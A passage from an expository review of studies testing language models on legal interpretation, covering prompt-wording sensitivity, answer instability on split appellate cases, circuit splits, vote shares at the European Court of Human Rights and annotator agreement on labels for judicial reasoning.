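Dawson Petersen, Abhishek Purushothama and Nathan Schneider later ran a similar test on GPT-5 in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026). They collected new human answers to disputes based on the same insurance material and used fewer wordings. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but its agreement with people was still lacking. Extra reasoning may help a model understand a convoluted question without bringing its interpretation of "accessory" closer to the public's.

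*Speaking of Language* (2026), an overview that covers the work of Schneider's laboratory, similarly reports that leading commercial models are less sensitive to framing than small models and that their answers correlate to some extent with people's, but that they can still give an implausible answer when required to answer yes or no.

Some frontier models are still sensitive to rewording. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote LegalBench scenarios from expert language into the words an ordinary person might use, once calmly and once in distress, while keeping the original instructions and scoring. At least one of the three frontier models it tested was almost completely robust, but the effect of the rewriting varied by model and area of law. This test changes the description of the facts rather than the form of the question. It is a more realistic challenge than a double negative, because a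 distressed client might well describe a problem in a way that makes the relevant facts harder to find.

Results from one current model are therefore a poor predictor of results from another, and the near-random answers of a small Llama model don't help predict how either will respond.

### Whether people would change their answers too

It would be unfair to expect a model to ignore wording completely if people don't. Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes in a question can affect the results, and that some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. A person asked whether a trampoline is landscaping, and what to call it if not, might also be more likely to answer "no".

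The original insurance survey can't show how large this effect would be, because participants only decided whether the policyholder was covered. The models also lacked the "can't decide" option that people had. A proper comparison would require giving each of the nine wordings to a separate group of people and measuring how far the percentages moved. The model's shifts would then count against it only to the extent that they exceeded the human shifts.

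It would also help to know which claims a model changes its answers on. Changes on claims that divide people evenly may reflect a real ambiguity in the policy, but a change on a claim that 29 out of 30 people would accept is a mistake.

### Good enough for a court

Arbel and Hoffman reply that a model doesn't have to be perfectly accurate to be useful, as long as it is harder to misuse than the methods courts already have. That standard is sensible, since nobody requires a dictionary's definitions to agree with survey results.

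The best evidence for their side comes from Eric Martínez's *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025), which compared GPT-4 with judges, lawyers and lay people on questions from decided US cases. GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78% of the items, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Martínez concluded that models can, under controlled conditions, track the lay consensus at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues got a similar figure from different data, but they argue that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong.

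Martínez has the stronger argument here, because if courts miss the lay consensus just as often, a model's error rate of a fifth is no reason to prefer courts. But his comparison of accuracy doesn't address Arbel and Hoffman's claim about misuse. To test that claim, someone would have to give lawyers a disputed term and a desired answer, then count how often they could get that answer by rewording a prompt and how often by choosing a dictionary. Lawyers have a limited number of dictionaries to choose from, but a practically endless supply of innocent-looking prompts. Waldon and colleagues warn that prompt-optimization software could soon search for the wording that produces the desired answer.

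But the other side could use the same software. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which concerns contracts, suggests treating a model's output as evidence that the parties introduce and contest and the judge weighs in a reasoned opinion. If the insurer's lawyer submitted the answer from the third row of the trampoline table, the contractor's lawyer could ask the question without its last sentence and show the court the difference. Both lawyers would need access to the same version of the model, which is one reason Waldon and colleagues recommend open models over commercial chatbots that change without notice. They also recommend reporting the answers to several wordings of a question.

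Even with the kind of locked prompt Kruse proposes, the answer would depend on the prompt's wording. In a close case, whoever wrote the prompt would largely decide whether the contractor gets paid.

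## Divided appeals courts in the United States

Federal appeals in the United States usually go to a panel of three judges, who mostly agree. When one dissents, experienced lawyers who read the same briefs have reached opposite conclusions, so the case was probably hard. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), two of SARA's creators, turned 500 of these split decisions into questions about which side should win and asked each model every question 20 times.

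The method uses a dissent as a sign that a case is difficult, which seems reasonable. The absence of a dissent does not necessarily mean that a case is easy, because judges sometimes disagree without dissenting. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) cites research showing that dissent rates do not reveal what share of appeals are easy.

### Turning an opinion into a question

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme left out opinions of under 10,000 characters, because short split decisions tend to depend on simple procedural points, and those of over 50,000, because they are hard to summarise briefly. They also left out lawsuits under state law that reach federal court only because the parties come from different states. State law varies, and they wanted questions governed by one body of law. About 13,000 split decisions since 1950 meet these conditions.

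OpenAI's o1 model then wrote the questions. For each case it produced three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the strongest arguments for each side. It was instructed to present the two sides with equal strength and not to hint at which had won. Because the original opinions were almost certainly in the models' training data, o1 also changed the names of people and organisations, though not of states, countries or government agencies. The questions average 665 words.

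The paper's example comes from a 1994 case about a Colorado statute. The state refused to release certain criminal justice records to anyone who wanted them for soliciting business. The director of a treatment programme and two lawyers claimed that this violated their right to free speech. The lawyers sent advertisements to people facing traffic and alcohol charges. In o1's version, the law firm is called Green & Brown and the dispute takes place in "Redwood Falls", but Colorado and several Supreme Court precedents keep their names. The question ends with an instruction to think step by step about whether the state or its challengers should prevail. In response to a follow-up query, the model must name only the winner.

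This case is about the Constitution rather than the meaning of a statute. Much of it depends on a test that courts devised for advertising, under which a restriction must be "no more extensive than is necessary" for the state's purpose. The question quotes neither that test nor the Colorado statute, so a model has to recall the test and cannot examine the statute's wording.

Purushothama and colleagues classify the task as predicting judgments, which requires weighing every issue in a case, and see no indication that the cases were chosen because they involved disputes about language. An appeal can also depend on the evidence, on procedure, or on how far to defer to the trial judge. The 500 questions therefore test legal judgment in general, and nobody has measured how much of that judgment is interpretation.

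### Twenty identical queries

Rewording a question can change a model's answer, but so can asking exactly the same question again. Stability measures how often the answer stays the same:

stability = times the most frequent answer appears / number of queries

If a model answers the same question 20 times, with 14 answers favouring one party and six favouring the other, its stability is 14/20, or 70%. Stability can't fall below 50% when there are only two possible answers. At 70%, two lawyers who each asked the question once would get different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

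Blair-Stanek and Van Durme set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose its most probable next word, so identical prompts should produce identical replies. They called a question unstable for a model if any of the model's 20 answers differed from the rest.

| Model | Unstable questions, of 500 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 | 50.4% |

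Only the companies could establish why this happens, but rounding is a plausible cause. Computers round long numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. If two possible next words are almost tied, that can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that word. Companies also spread queries over many machines, which may do the arithmetic slightly differently.

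GPT-4o and Gemini had a disproportionate number of questions with stability just under 100%, so "unstable" often means one stray answer rather than a near-even split. But 20 queries per question will miss some instability. If a model gives its less common answer 5% of the time, all 20 answers will be the same about 36% of the time, and the question will look stable.

A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how they weighed the arguments. On the Colorado question, all three models sometimes answered that the restriction was no broader than necessary and sometimes that it was too broad. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to a Virginia judge whom the state's supreme court removed from the bench for deciding a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. The comparison is a little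 harsh, since the models' reasoning was sound each time, but someone who lost a case because of a rounding difference would have much the same complaint as someone who lost on a coin toss.

These results give little evidence that instability reveals which legal questions have no settled answer. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, about twice the 11 or 12 expected if instability were independent across models. The correlations between the models' stability scores were also low, at 0.12 to 0.18. Most of the instability was therefore specific to one model rather than a property of the question. However, every question had divided a panel of judges, so the results don't show whether instability could separate hard questions from easy ones.

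Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1 on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on 14 of them, or 28% (with a margin of error of 12 points), which is lower than GPT-4o's 43% even though o1's temperature was fixed at 1. They conclude that o1 is 96% likely to be the more stable model, but this misreads a p-value of 0.04 as the probability that the two models are equally unstable.

The versions of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini in the main experiment all date from autumn 2024. Nobody appears to have published a full rerun with newer models, so the percentages can't be applied to current ones.

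### Better than a coin, or not

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also checked how often each model agreed with the court. They expected agreement near 50% because the judges themselves had split, but thought a good model should do slightly better, since the winning side's arguments were probably a bit stronger and the ruling itself moved the law in the winner's direction. They report that GPT-4o and Claude beat chance, that Gemini did worse, and that the differences are statistically significant.

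Whether they are depends on the margin of error. For a percentage, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of answers that agree with the court, and n is the number of independent answers. With p near 0.5 and n = 10,000, the margin is 0.98 points, the figure in the paper. But the 10,000 answers consist of 20 answers to each of 500 questions. Claude usually gave the same answer all 20 times, so the 19 repeats add almost no information about how often it agrees with courts. If each question counts once, n is 500 and the margin grows to about 4.4 points. The paper uses 500 when it calculates margins for the share of unstable questions.

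The last column below is a recalculation and does not appear in the paper.

| Model | Agreement with the court | Range with n = 10,000 | Range with n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.9% | 52.9% to 54.9% | 49.5% to 58.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.9% | 51.9% to 53.9% | 48.5% to 57.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.4% | 45.5% to 47.4% | 42.1% to 50.8% |

Every range in the last column includes 50%. These ranges are the widest plausible ones, because a model that changes its answer to a question has a less extreme average on that question, which narrows the margin. Claude rarely changed its answer, so its margin can't be much below 4.1 points, and its result is compatible with guessing. GPT-4o beat chance by 3.9 points, with a margin between 3.3 and 4.4. Gemini fell short of chance by 3.6 points, with a margin between 3.1 and 4.4. Whether those two results are also compatible with guessing won't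 be clear until someone recalculates the margins from the answers to each question.

A coin toss may also be the wrong comparison. The paper doesn't report how often each kind of party won, and if the government usually did, a model could beat 50% by always siding with it. Giving the same summaries to lawyers would be more informative, since nobody knows whether they would agree with the courts 55% of the time or 75%.

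### What agreement with the majority measures

A new model that agreed with the courts on 65% of the questions might be better at judging legal arguments, but the questions are badly suited to showing this. To the extent that o1 made the two sides equally strong, it removed the differences that might have shown which was right. The judges also had full briefs and the record of the case, while the model has 665 words, so its disagreement with the court is weak evidence of poor judgment.

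The court's authority could also produce agreement. A majority's published opinion becomes law in its part of the country, and later cases and commentary build on it. A model that has learned from those texts may favour the majority's answer because the ruling made it correct, whether or not it was the better answer beforehand. Changes in the law can also lead a model to disagree with the court. The Colorado question omits the case's date, 1994, so a model that applies today's law on free speech could correctly reach a different answer.

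The outcome can also depend on which judges heard the case. Each appeals court has more judges than sit on a panel, and a different three might have split two to one the other way, just as the Chamber decisions in Steging and Zbiegień's study could have been different. A model that gives the dissenter's answer agrees with a third of the judges who heard the case but scores zero. Using the vote share as the target would not help, because it is two to one in every case.

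The models agreed with one another far more than with the courts. GPT-4o and Claude agreed 79% of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 72%, and Gemini and Claude 70%, whereas two models whose answers were unrelated would agree about half the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the case summaries may favour one side, or that similar training leads models to similar answers. In the Colorado example, the summary names four precedents in the challengers' arguments and only one in the state's, which could influence a reader regardless of the merits. Testing the models on new summaries written by a different model would help separate these explanations. If the models then changed sides together, the original summaries were probably slanted.

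As with disputed LegalBench labels, the models' agreement doesn't prove the court wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that their combined votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. That result may not hold for legal questions.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, avoid the problem by not treating the court's answer as correct. They took five of the 500 questions and added five split decisions from England and Wales and five from Ireland. They think such questions have no uncontroversial ground truth. They have stronger and weaker models argue each side, then measure how much the quality of the advocates changes another model's decision. A good judge should be open to persuasion without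 simply siding with the better advocate. Split decisions suit this method because the researchers don't need to know who was right.

### Newer models and Supreme Court cases

Newer models give the majority's answer far more often, at least on Supreme Court cases. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 110 cases with exactly one majority opinion and one dissent. Each model received a summary of the facts and a yes-or-no question on which the two opinions disagreed. With no information about any judge, the models gave the majority's answer 91% of the time on average, ranging from 77% for Qwen3.7-Flash to 97% for Claude Opus 5.

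The rise from 54% to 97% is more likely due to models remembering the outcomes than to progress in legal interpretation. The dissenting justices were expert readers with full access to the arguments, so skill alone is unlikely to make a model side with the majority almost every time. Supreme Court decisions also attract much more commentary than those of the appeals courts. The test uses each selected justice's most recent cases, up to June 2025, which models released in 2026 could easily have seen in training. Still, the figures alone aren't enough to distinguish memory from skill.

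The main experiment gives some further support for this explanation. Zheng and colleagues gave each model an unnamed profile of a judge's legal philosophy, based on the judge's earlier opinions, and asked it to predict how that judge would answer. The models were right 83% of the time when the judge had sided with the majority, but only 41% of the time when the judge had dissented, so they usually gave the majority's answer even for dissenters. Remembered outcomes would have this effect, but so would profiles with too little information about the judge.

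Cases decided after a model's release offer a cleaner test. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on every case argued in the Supreme Court term that began in October 2025. All four models were released before the term began. They predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but conventional measures overstated their performance. Even an accurate forecast would reflect knowledge of the nine justices as well as skill in reading the law.

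Easy cases can also hide how much the outcome depends on which judges decide. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to vote on 1,749 Supreme Court cases, and most agreed about equally often with Democratic and Republican appointees. This is weak evidence of neutrality because many of the cases were unanimous or nearly so, and a model can agree with both groups at once on those. The models' votes in the divided cases would be better evidence.

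### The same statute in different circuits

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme left out state-law disputes because federal law is supposed to be largely the same everywhere, but often it isn't. The country has 13 federal appeals courts, known as circuits, and a circuit split arises when two or more of them reach different conclusions on the same question of federal law. The Supreme Court can resolve a split nationwide, but it issued only 64 signed opinions in its 2024 term, while the 12 regional circuits published 3,420 opinions in the 2025 fiscal year. These figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), which also lists 97 decisions from 2025 that created or widened splits and still stood in July 2026. *Resolving Circuit Splits* (Rinder, 2026) cites research showing that the Supreme Court resolves only about a third of circuit splits.

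Within a circuit, the first published decision on a question generally binds later panels until the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes the rule. A disputed statute can therefore have one definite meaning in Virginia and another in Illinois.

One split on the list concerns a statute on lawsuits that a defendant has wrongly moved from state court to federal court. The federal judge who sends the case back can order the defendant to pay the other side's legal fees. Suppose the defendant appeals against that order and loses. Whether the winner can also recover the cost of the appeal depends on the circuit:

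| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the statute provide for these fees in the Fourth Circuit? | No |
| Does it provide for them in the Seventh Circuit? | Yes |
| Does it provide for them in a circuit that has not ruled? | Unsettled |
| Which circuit reads the statute better? | Disputed |

In 2025 the Fourth Circuit reasoned that the statute allows fees only as part of an order sending a case back to state court, which an appeals court cannot issue. The Seventh Circuit awards the fees automatically.

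Naming either circuit gives the question a gold label, but a model can then answer correctly by finding the controlling decision, without forming any view of what the statute means. The question then tests legal research, which lawyers need, but not the ability to choose between two readings. Asking for the best reading nationally tests that ability, but there is no agreed answer to score against.

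Naming the circuit does not always determine the correct answer. In a 2025 case about which party must prove that a lawsuit is in the right district, the Sixth Circuit cited Seventh Circuit decisions for both positions, each interpreting a different statute. In another case, on suits that seek both damages and a declaration of the parties' rights, it described at least four approaches among the circuits, too many for a yes-or-no question to capture. The gold labels also need dates, because a later ruling can make any of them wrong.

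### Ten queries from 2024

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) includes ten questions about circuit splits in its test of AI legal research tools. One asks whether prosecutors in the Sixth Circuit must prove that a person accused of harboring undocumented immigrants acted intentionally. The researchers took the splits from Bloomberg Law articles and used the articles' descriptions of each circuit's rule as the answer key. They also checked whether later decisions had overruled any of the cases cited. Each question names a circuit, so it has one governing answer.

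They graded full written answers rather than single words. To count as accurate, an answer had to be correct and cite authority that supported it in the right jurisdiction. A tool that stated the Sixth Circuit's rule correctly but relied on an inapplicable Seventh Circuit case would fail. A yes-or-no score would miss that mistake, which could badly embarrass a lawyer who repeated it in a brief.

The paper gives no separate result for the ten questions on splits, and one would have meant little because a single answer would move the score by ten points. It groups them with 60 others on recent Supreme Court rulings, changes in the law and local court rules. The tools made false claims slightly more often on this group than on general legal research. Across all 202 questions, LexisNexis's tool was accurate 65% of the time and Westlaw's 42%. These figures are from spring 2024 and are a poor guide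 to current products.

In another part of the test, Westlaw's tool made an error about circuit law. It correctly described a ruling by a Ninth Circuit panel but attributed it to the full court, which had overruled the panel on that point. A lawyer relying on that answer would have believed the opposite of the circuit's actual rule.

No larger benchmark built on circuit splits seems to have followed. The Congressional Research Service's list would be a good starting point, because it gives the ruling in each case and cites the decisions that conflict with it. A tester could ask about a circuit on each side of a split, then ask what the statute means without naming a circuit. The rulings would supply gold labels for the questions that name a circuit. For the question that doesn't, the tester could check whether the model reports the disagreement, which is a fact even though the better reading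 is disputed. On the legal fees question, a model that answered "No" for both circuits would lose a point for the Seventh, even if the Fourth Circuit's reading is the better one.

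## Judges' vote shares at the European Court of Human Rights

Every divided case in the American study was decided two to one, so the votes could not show which cases were closer. The European Court of Human Rights has larger panels and publishes how many judges voted each way. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024) uses those counts as ground truth to test whether a model's probability of a violation matches the share of judges who voted for one, as well as whether the model predicts which side won.

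### Predicting violations from the facts

The court hears complaints that a state has violated particular articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, and the judges vote on each article they examine. In Xu and colleagues' test, a model reads the facts of a case and the numbers of the articles allegedly violated, then gives the probability that the court found each article violated.

This task is outcome prediction, which only partly depends on interpretation. Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a hearing within a "reasonable time". If a lawsuit over a flat takes nine years, the judges have to decide what "reasonable" means and whether the courts or the applicant caused the delays. The model's input includes neither the article's text nor the precedents on it, so the model can only learn which kinds of facts accompanied violations in earlier cases.

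The court's staff write up the facts after both sides have responded. In the finished account, they may already stress whatever the judges found important, which would make the task easier than a real forecast.

According to *The Judge Variable* (2025), a 2016 study reported 79% accuracy on this task with 584 cases, critics got lower figures on larger datasets, and neural networks reached up to 82% on about 11,000 cases in 2019. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found that only 1,143 of the 5,263 cases labelled as non-violations in the 2019 dataset actually were. In most of the others, the court had declared the complaint inadmissible without deciding whether there was a violation.

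### From votes to percentages

The court's judgments record votes in standard sentences, such as one holding "by nine votes to eight" that there was no violation. Xu and colleagues wrote text-matching rules to extract the numbers and turned them into shares:

| Votes for and against a violation | Usual label | Share for a violation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–0 | Violation | 100% | 0 |
| 6–1 | Violation | 86% | 0.41 |
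| 5–2 | Violation | 71% | 0.60 |
| 4–3 | Violation | 57% | 0.68 |
| 8–9 | No violation | 47% | 0.69 |

An ordinary dataset gives the first four rows the same label. Entropy measures how evenly the judges divided. If p is the share who voted for a violation, then:

entropy = −[p × ln(p) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)]

The dataset, SV-ECHR, covers about 11,000 cases and ten articles of the Convention. It has 17,604 pairs, each matching a case with an article allegedly violated, and the judges split on about 7% of them. Roughly 60% of the split votes in seven-judge Chambers had a single dissenter. The test set, from 2017 to 2019, has 1,463 unanimous pairs and 112 split ones, so the study's main results about models and divided judges rest on only 112 pairs. An appendix adds results for 135 split pairs from a separate set of cases that the researchers used for tuning.

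### More mistakes, but little sign of doubt

Xu and colleagues tested BERT and LegalBERT, text classifiers from 2018 and 2020 that are now mostly of historical interest. They left out large language models partly because researchers had not agreed on how to measure those models' calibration.

LegalBERT did better on unanimous pairs, with an F1 score of 69.3, than on split ones, where it scored 53.7. F1 balances missed violations against false alarms, and 100 is perfect. To measure difficulty more directly, the researchers also trained a copy of the model without the facts and compared the two:

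difficulty score = log₂ p(outcome, given the facts) − log₂ p(outcome, without the facts)

If the facts raise the probability of the actual outcome from 40% to 80%, the score is 1. A higher score means an easier case. LegalBERT averaged 0.77 on unanimous pairs and −0.12 on split ones, so on split votes the facts slightly lowered, on average, the probability it gave the actual outcome.

LegalBERT often gave probabilities near 0% or 100% in cases that divided the judges, although a model's probabilities should be less extreme for cases that are hard for it. Among the split votes, its difficulty scores were also almost unrelated to how evenly the judges split (a correlation of −0.07).

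A model that is well calibrated to judges' votes can be poorly calibrated to case outcomes. For example, if five of seven judges voted for a violation in each of 100 cases, a model that gave each case a 71% chance of a violation would match the vote share. But the court found a violation in all 100 cases, so the model's probabilities would be 29 points too low as predictions of the outcome.

Xu and colleagues measured both. For votes, they took the difference between the model's probability and the share of judges. They also tried two remedies. One was to train the model on vote shares instead of outcomes. The other, temperature scaling, divides the model's internal scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The table gives average errors in percentage points:

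| Version of LegalBERT | Error against votes, unanimous pairs | Error against votes, split pairs | Error against outcomes, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 41 | 24 |
| Trained on vote shares | 25 | 41 | 22 |
| Temperature-scaled | 37 | 28 | 3 |

The improvement from 41 to 28 points on split votes is mostly illusory, as Xu and colleagues recognise. The scaling constant of about 5.5 turns a probability of 95% into 63% and pulls all other probabilities toward 50% too. If 60% of split votes are six to one, a model that always answered 50% would miss the Chamber's split votes by an average of 24 to 30 points. The scaled model does no better than that, and the original does worse.

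On the same assumption, a model that always picked the winning side with complete certainty would miss by only 20 to 26 points, so overconfidence alone can't explain the original's error of 41. Much of LegalBERT's error must come from picking the losing side, and that part of the error is weak evidence of whether the model can detect doubt.

Training on vote shares probably changed so little because the judges split on only 960 of the 14,513 training pairs, and the rest kept their labels of 0% or 100%. Steging and Zbiegień included vote shares among the nine labelling methods they tried on the same court's fair-trial cases. On Chamber cases, models trained on shares scored 14.5 and models trained on outcomes scored 14.4. On Grand Chamber cases, models trained on shares did somewhat better, but the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs.

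*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026), a study from the legal AI company JudicialMind, tested newer models on a similar task. It gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the facts of 200 cases, half of which involved a violation. Claude gave a random violation case a higher probability of violation than a random non-violation case 83% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 85% of the time. A simple word-frequency program trained on 9,000 of the court's earlier cases did so 84% of the time. The language models had no such training, but they had probably seen many of the judgments, so matching the simpler program is not an impressive result.

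When Saka compared the models' probabilities with case outcomes, they were off by 16 and 21 percentage points on average. He did not compare them with the judges' votes, so it remains unclear whether current models give less confident predictions when judges are divided. The votes are public, and checking would take little effort.

### Why judges disagree

Xu and colleagues sorted the possible reasons for a split vote into a taxonomy. Some reasons lie in the case:

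- **Ambiguity in the law.** The states that drafted the Convention kept its wording flexible, so judges can justify more than one outcome from the same sources.
- **Complex facts.** A long or inconsistent account leaves more room for judges to read it differently.
- **Context.** Social and political circumstances may matter even though the law gives no precise rule for them. The court gives extra protection to "vulnerable" applicants, for example, but has never defined the word.

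Judges also disagree because they come from 46 countries with different legal traditions and hold different values. Votes can differ over time too, as judges change their minds and case law changes. The researchers expected carelessness to explain almost none of the disagreement.

An interpretation test is meant to measure only the doubt that comes from ambiguity in the law. Judges' vote shares also reflect unclear facts and the judges' backgrounds, so a model would have to predict the effects of those too to match the shares perfectly. These sources of disagreement are hard to separate in practice. For example, deciding whether an applicant is vulnerable involves both an undefined legal term and a judge's own values.

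To see which reasons mattered, Xu and colleagues chose features that they could look up for each case and compared the average entropy of the votes with and without each feature:

| Feature | Reason it stands for | Entropy without it | Entropy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court lists the case as a "key case" | Ambiguity in the law | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| The state has a high democratic reputation | Context | 0.48 | 0.51 |
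| The applicant is vulnerable | Context | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| The Grand Chamber decided the case | Judges' values | 0.50 | 0.49 |

They conclude that disagreement comes mainly from social and political context, but the evidence for this is thin. Because 93% of the votes were unanimous, the average entropy over all votes would be about 0.04, so averages near 0.5 must come from split votes alone. The comparison therefore shows how evenly judges divided when a vote was split, but not whether any of these features predicts a split.

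The difference is largest for vulnerable applicants, but the paper's test statistic of −1.89 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, not the printed 0.006. The difference for the state's reputation is clear but tiny. The difference for key cases was the opposite of what the researchers expected, possibly because the court chooses key cases after the judgment and prefers ones on which its judges agreed. The study had no feature representing complex facts, so it did not test that explanation.

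### What a share of seven votes measures

A 5–2 vote does not mean there was a 71% chance that the law was on the applicant's side. Seven votes would be a very small sample even for a poll of the court's judges. If the seven judges had been drawn at random and had voted independently, a 5–2 result would be compatible with support anywhere from 29% to 96% among all the judges.

Judges also don't vote independently. They deliberate first, whereas the people in the vehicle survey answered alone. A good argument during deliberation can turn a likely 4–3 into a 7–0, and a judge with mild doubts may decide that a dissent isn't worth writing.

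The panel includes the judge from the state accused of the violation, so it isn't a random sample of judges. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that these national judges dissent more often than other judges when the court finds a violation. Some 6–1 votes may therefore reflect one judge's tie to the losing state, and a model that put the probability of a violation at 99% instead of 86% in such a case might be right about the law.

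A unanimous vote is also an unreliable sign that the law was clear. Under the Convention, the three-judge Committees that handle routine cases can give judgment only if all three judges agree, so any Committee judgments in the dataset must be unanimous. The seven judges of a Chamber can also agree on a question that was previously unsettled, and the Grand Chamber can later disagree with them.

When Steging and Zbiegień trained models only on unanimous Chamber cases, the models still did barely better than chance on Grand Chamber cases. For one divided Chamber case, models trained on unanimous cases gave an average prediction of 0.02, where 1 means a violation. Models trained to predict a violation if even one judge voted for it gave the same case 0.93. Reading the case revealed no clear reason for the difference.

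A vote share also leaves out the judges' reasons. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, argue that where one decision has to bind everyone, an AI system can still preserve disagreement in its reasoning, much as courts publish dissents alongside the ruling. That suggests testers could make better use of this court's records by asking a model for the strongest reading on each side and comparing its answers with the majority and dissenting opinions. This would test interpretation far more directly than a percentage does, although someone would have to grade the answers.

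### Which facts support the outcome

Lawyers who agree about an outcome may still disagree about the reasons for it. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2023), two human-rights lawyers, one of them a former case lawyer at the court, read the facts of 40 of its cases. For each of 76 pairs of a case and an article allegedly violated, they predicted the outcome and highlighted the words that supported their prediction, which researchers call a rationale.

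The lawyers' average kappa was 0.24, and the highest was 0.56. The average case ran to 2,764 words, of which one lawyer marked about 485 and the other 373. With selections of that size, a kappa of 0.24 means that they both marked roughly 150 of the same words. Word-by-word scoring is harsh because it lowers agreement when two people mark the same event but start and stop in different places. Even so, each lawyer left out most of the words the other marked.

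The instructions caused some of the lawyers' disagreement. Article 6 contains many separate rights, and the lawyers knew only that the applicant had invoked the article, not which part. Their kappa averaged 0.15 on Article 6, compared with 0.26 on other articles. They also agreed less on cases with more paragraphs, which is some evidence that complex facts produce disagreement, at least among lawyers choosing facts.

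The lawyers agreed more when the judges had split (average kappa 0.34) than when the judges were unanimous (0.22). The 2023 paper suggests that the law had settled by the time the lawyers read these cases. Another possibility is that people agree on which facts matter in a close case but disagree on what legal conclusion follows from them. The lawyers' predictions fit this explanation, since they agreed more about the relevant facts when they predicted different outcomes. Either way, split votes and disagreement over rationales do not measure the same uncertainty.

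BERT-type models relied on quite different words from either lawyer, with kappas of about 0.1. Namazov and colleagues got a similar result when a legal expert judged the passages that two automatic techniques picked out as LegalBERT's reasons in ten cases. In nine of the ten cases for one technique, and seven for the other, the passages neither supported a violation nor gave enough information to infer one. Many were scraps such as "agreement . 7 . on", which have no legal meaning on their own. This is partly because of the techniques, one of which could select runs of as few as five word fragments.

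Experts seem to agree more when they judge someone else's selection than when they make their own. While training for that study, four legal experts marked whether individual passages supported a violation. Their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa's, was 0.73 for one technique and 0.53 for the other. But they rejected more than 90% of the passages, and agreeing that a passage is useless is easier than agreeing on which 400 words decide a case.

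## Lawyers labelling court decisions

Lawyers who disagree about whether a court read a statute correctly can still agree on how it did so. A critic of the majority in *Smith v. United States* would accept that it relied on the natural meaning of "used". Labels for a court's reasoning should therefore be easier to agree on than labels for what the law means, but trained annotators often disagree about them too. How a research team resolves these disagreements can change which model scores highest.

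### "Formal" and "grand" opinions

For *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023), four upper-year law students labelled paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions issued between 1870 and 2014. The two main labels come from the legal realist Karl Llewellyn. In "formal" reasoning, a court applies a rule as part of a closed, mechanical system and keeps political, social and economic choices out of the decision. In "grand" reasoning, the court treats the law as unfinished and looks for a result that makes sense politically, socially and economically. Paragraphs that do neither, such as those on procedure, get the label "none".

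The codebook, the annotators' written instructions, illustrates the formal and grand styles with cases on the same ban on job discrimination. In the formal example, the Court looks up "discriminate" in a 1954 dictionary. In the grand example, the Court refuses to read the ban literally because doing so would outlaw a voluntary plan to end racial segregation at work, which would defeat the law's purpose.

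The students spent the spring of 2023 labelling paragraphs, measuring their agreement each week and discussing the paragraphs they disagreed on. Agreement rose after the team added a chart that broke the choice of label into a series of questions. It reached 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two annotators. The researchers discarded the paragraphs labelled before agreement was decent and kept 2,748, of which 68% were labelled "none".

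A student who was unsure could flag a paragraph as "low confidence", and the group then discussed it and decided its label by majority vote. The students flagged only 101 paragraphs, or under 4%. With these proportions of labels, an alpha of 0.63 implies that two students would disagree on about 18% of paragraphs. Many disputable labels therefore probably went into the dataset without a vote, because the student who chose them felt sure.

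LegalBERT, the old classifier from the European Court studies, did best after training on the students' labels. Its F1 score averaged 70 out of 100, with 88 on "none", 68 on "grand" and 55 on "formal", which was also the label the students flagged most often. GPT-4 received the codebook's definitions but no training on the labels. The paper reports an average of 22 for it, but GPT-4's scores on the three labels (58, 44 and 36) average 46. The lower figure may come from scoring software that counted a few stray replies as extra labels with a score of zero. GPT-4 did poorly on either figure. It labelled far too many paragraphs "formal", and only 23% of those were correct.

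Thalken and colleagues also ran the trained classifier on the Court's other opinions about statutes. It labelled more opinions as formal before the First World War, more as grand in the middle of the century, and more as formal again in the 1980s, much as legal historians had described. This match is some evidence that the labels capture more than four students' habits, although the definitions of formal and grand reasoning came from the same body of scholarship.

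### French courts that apply a rule without naming it

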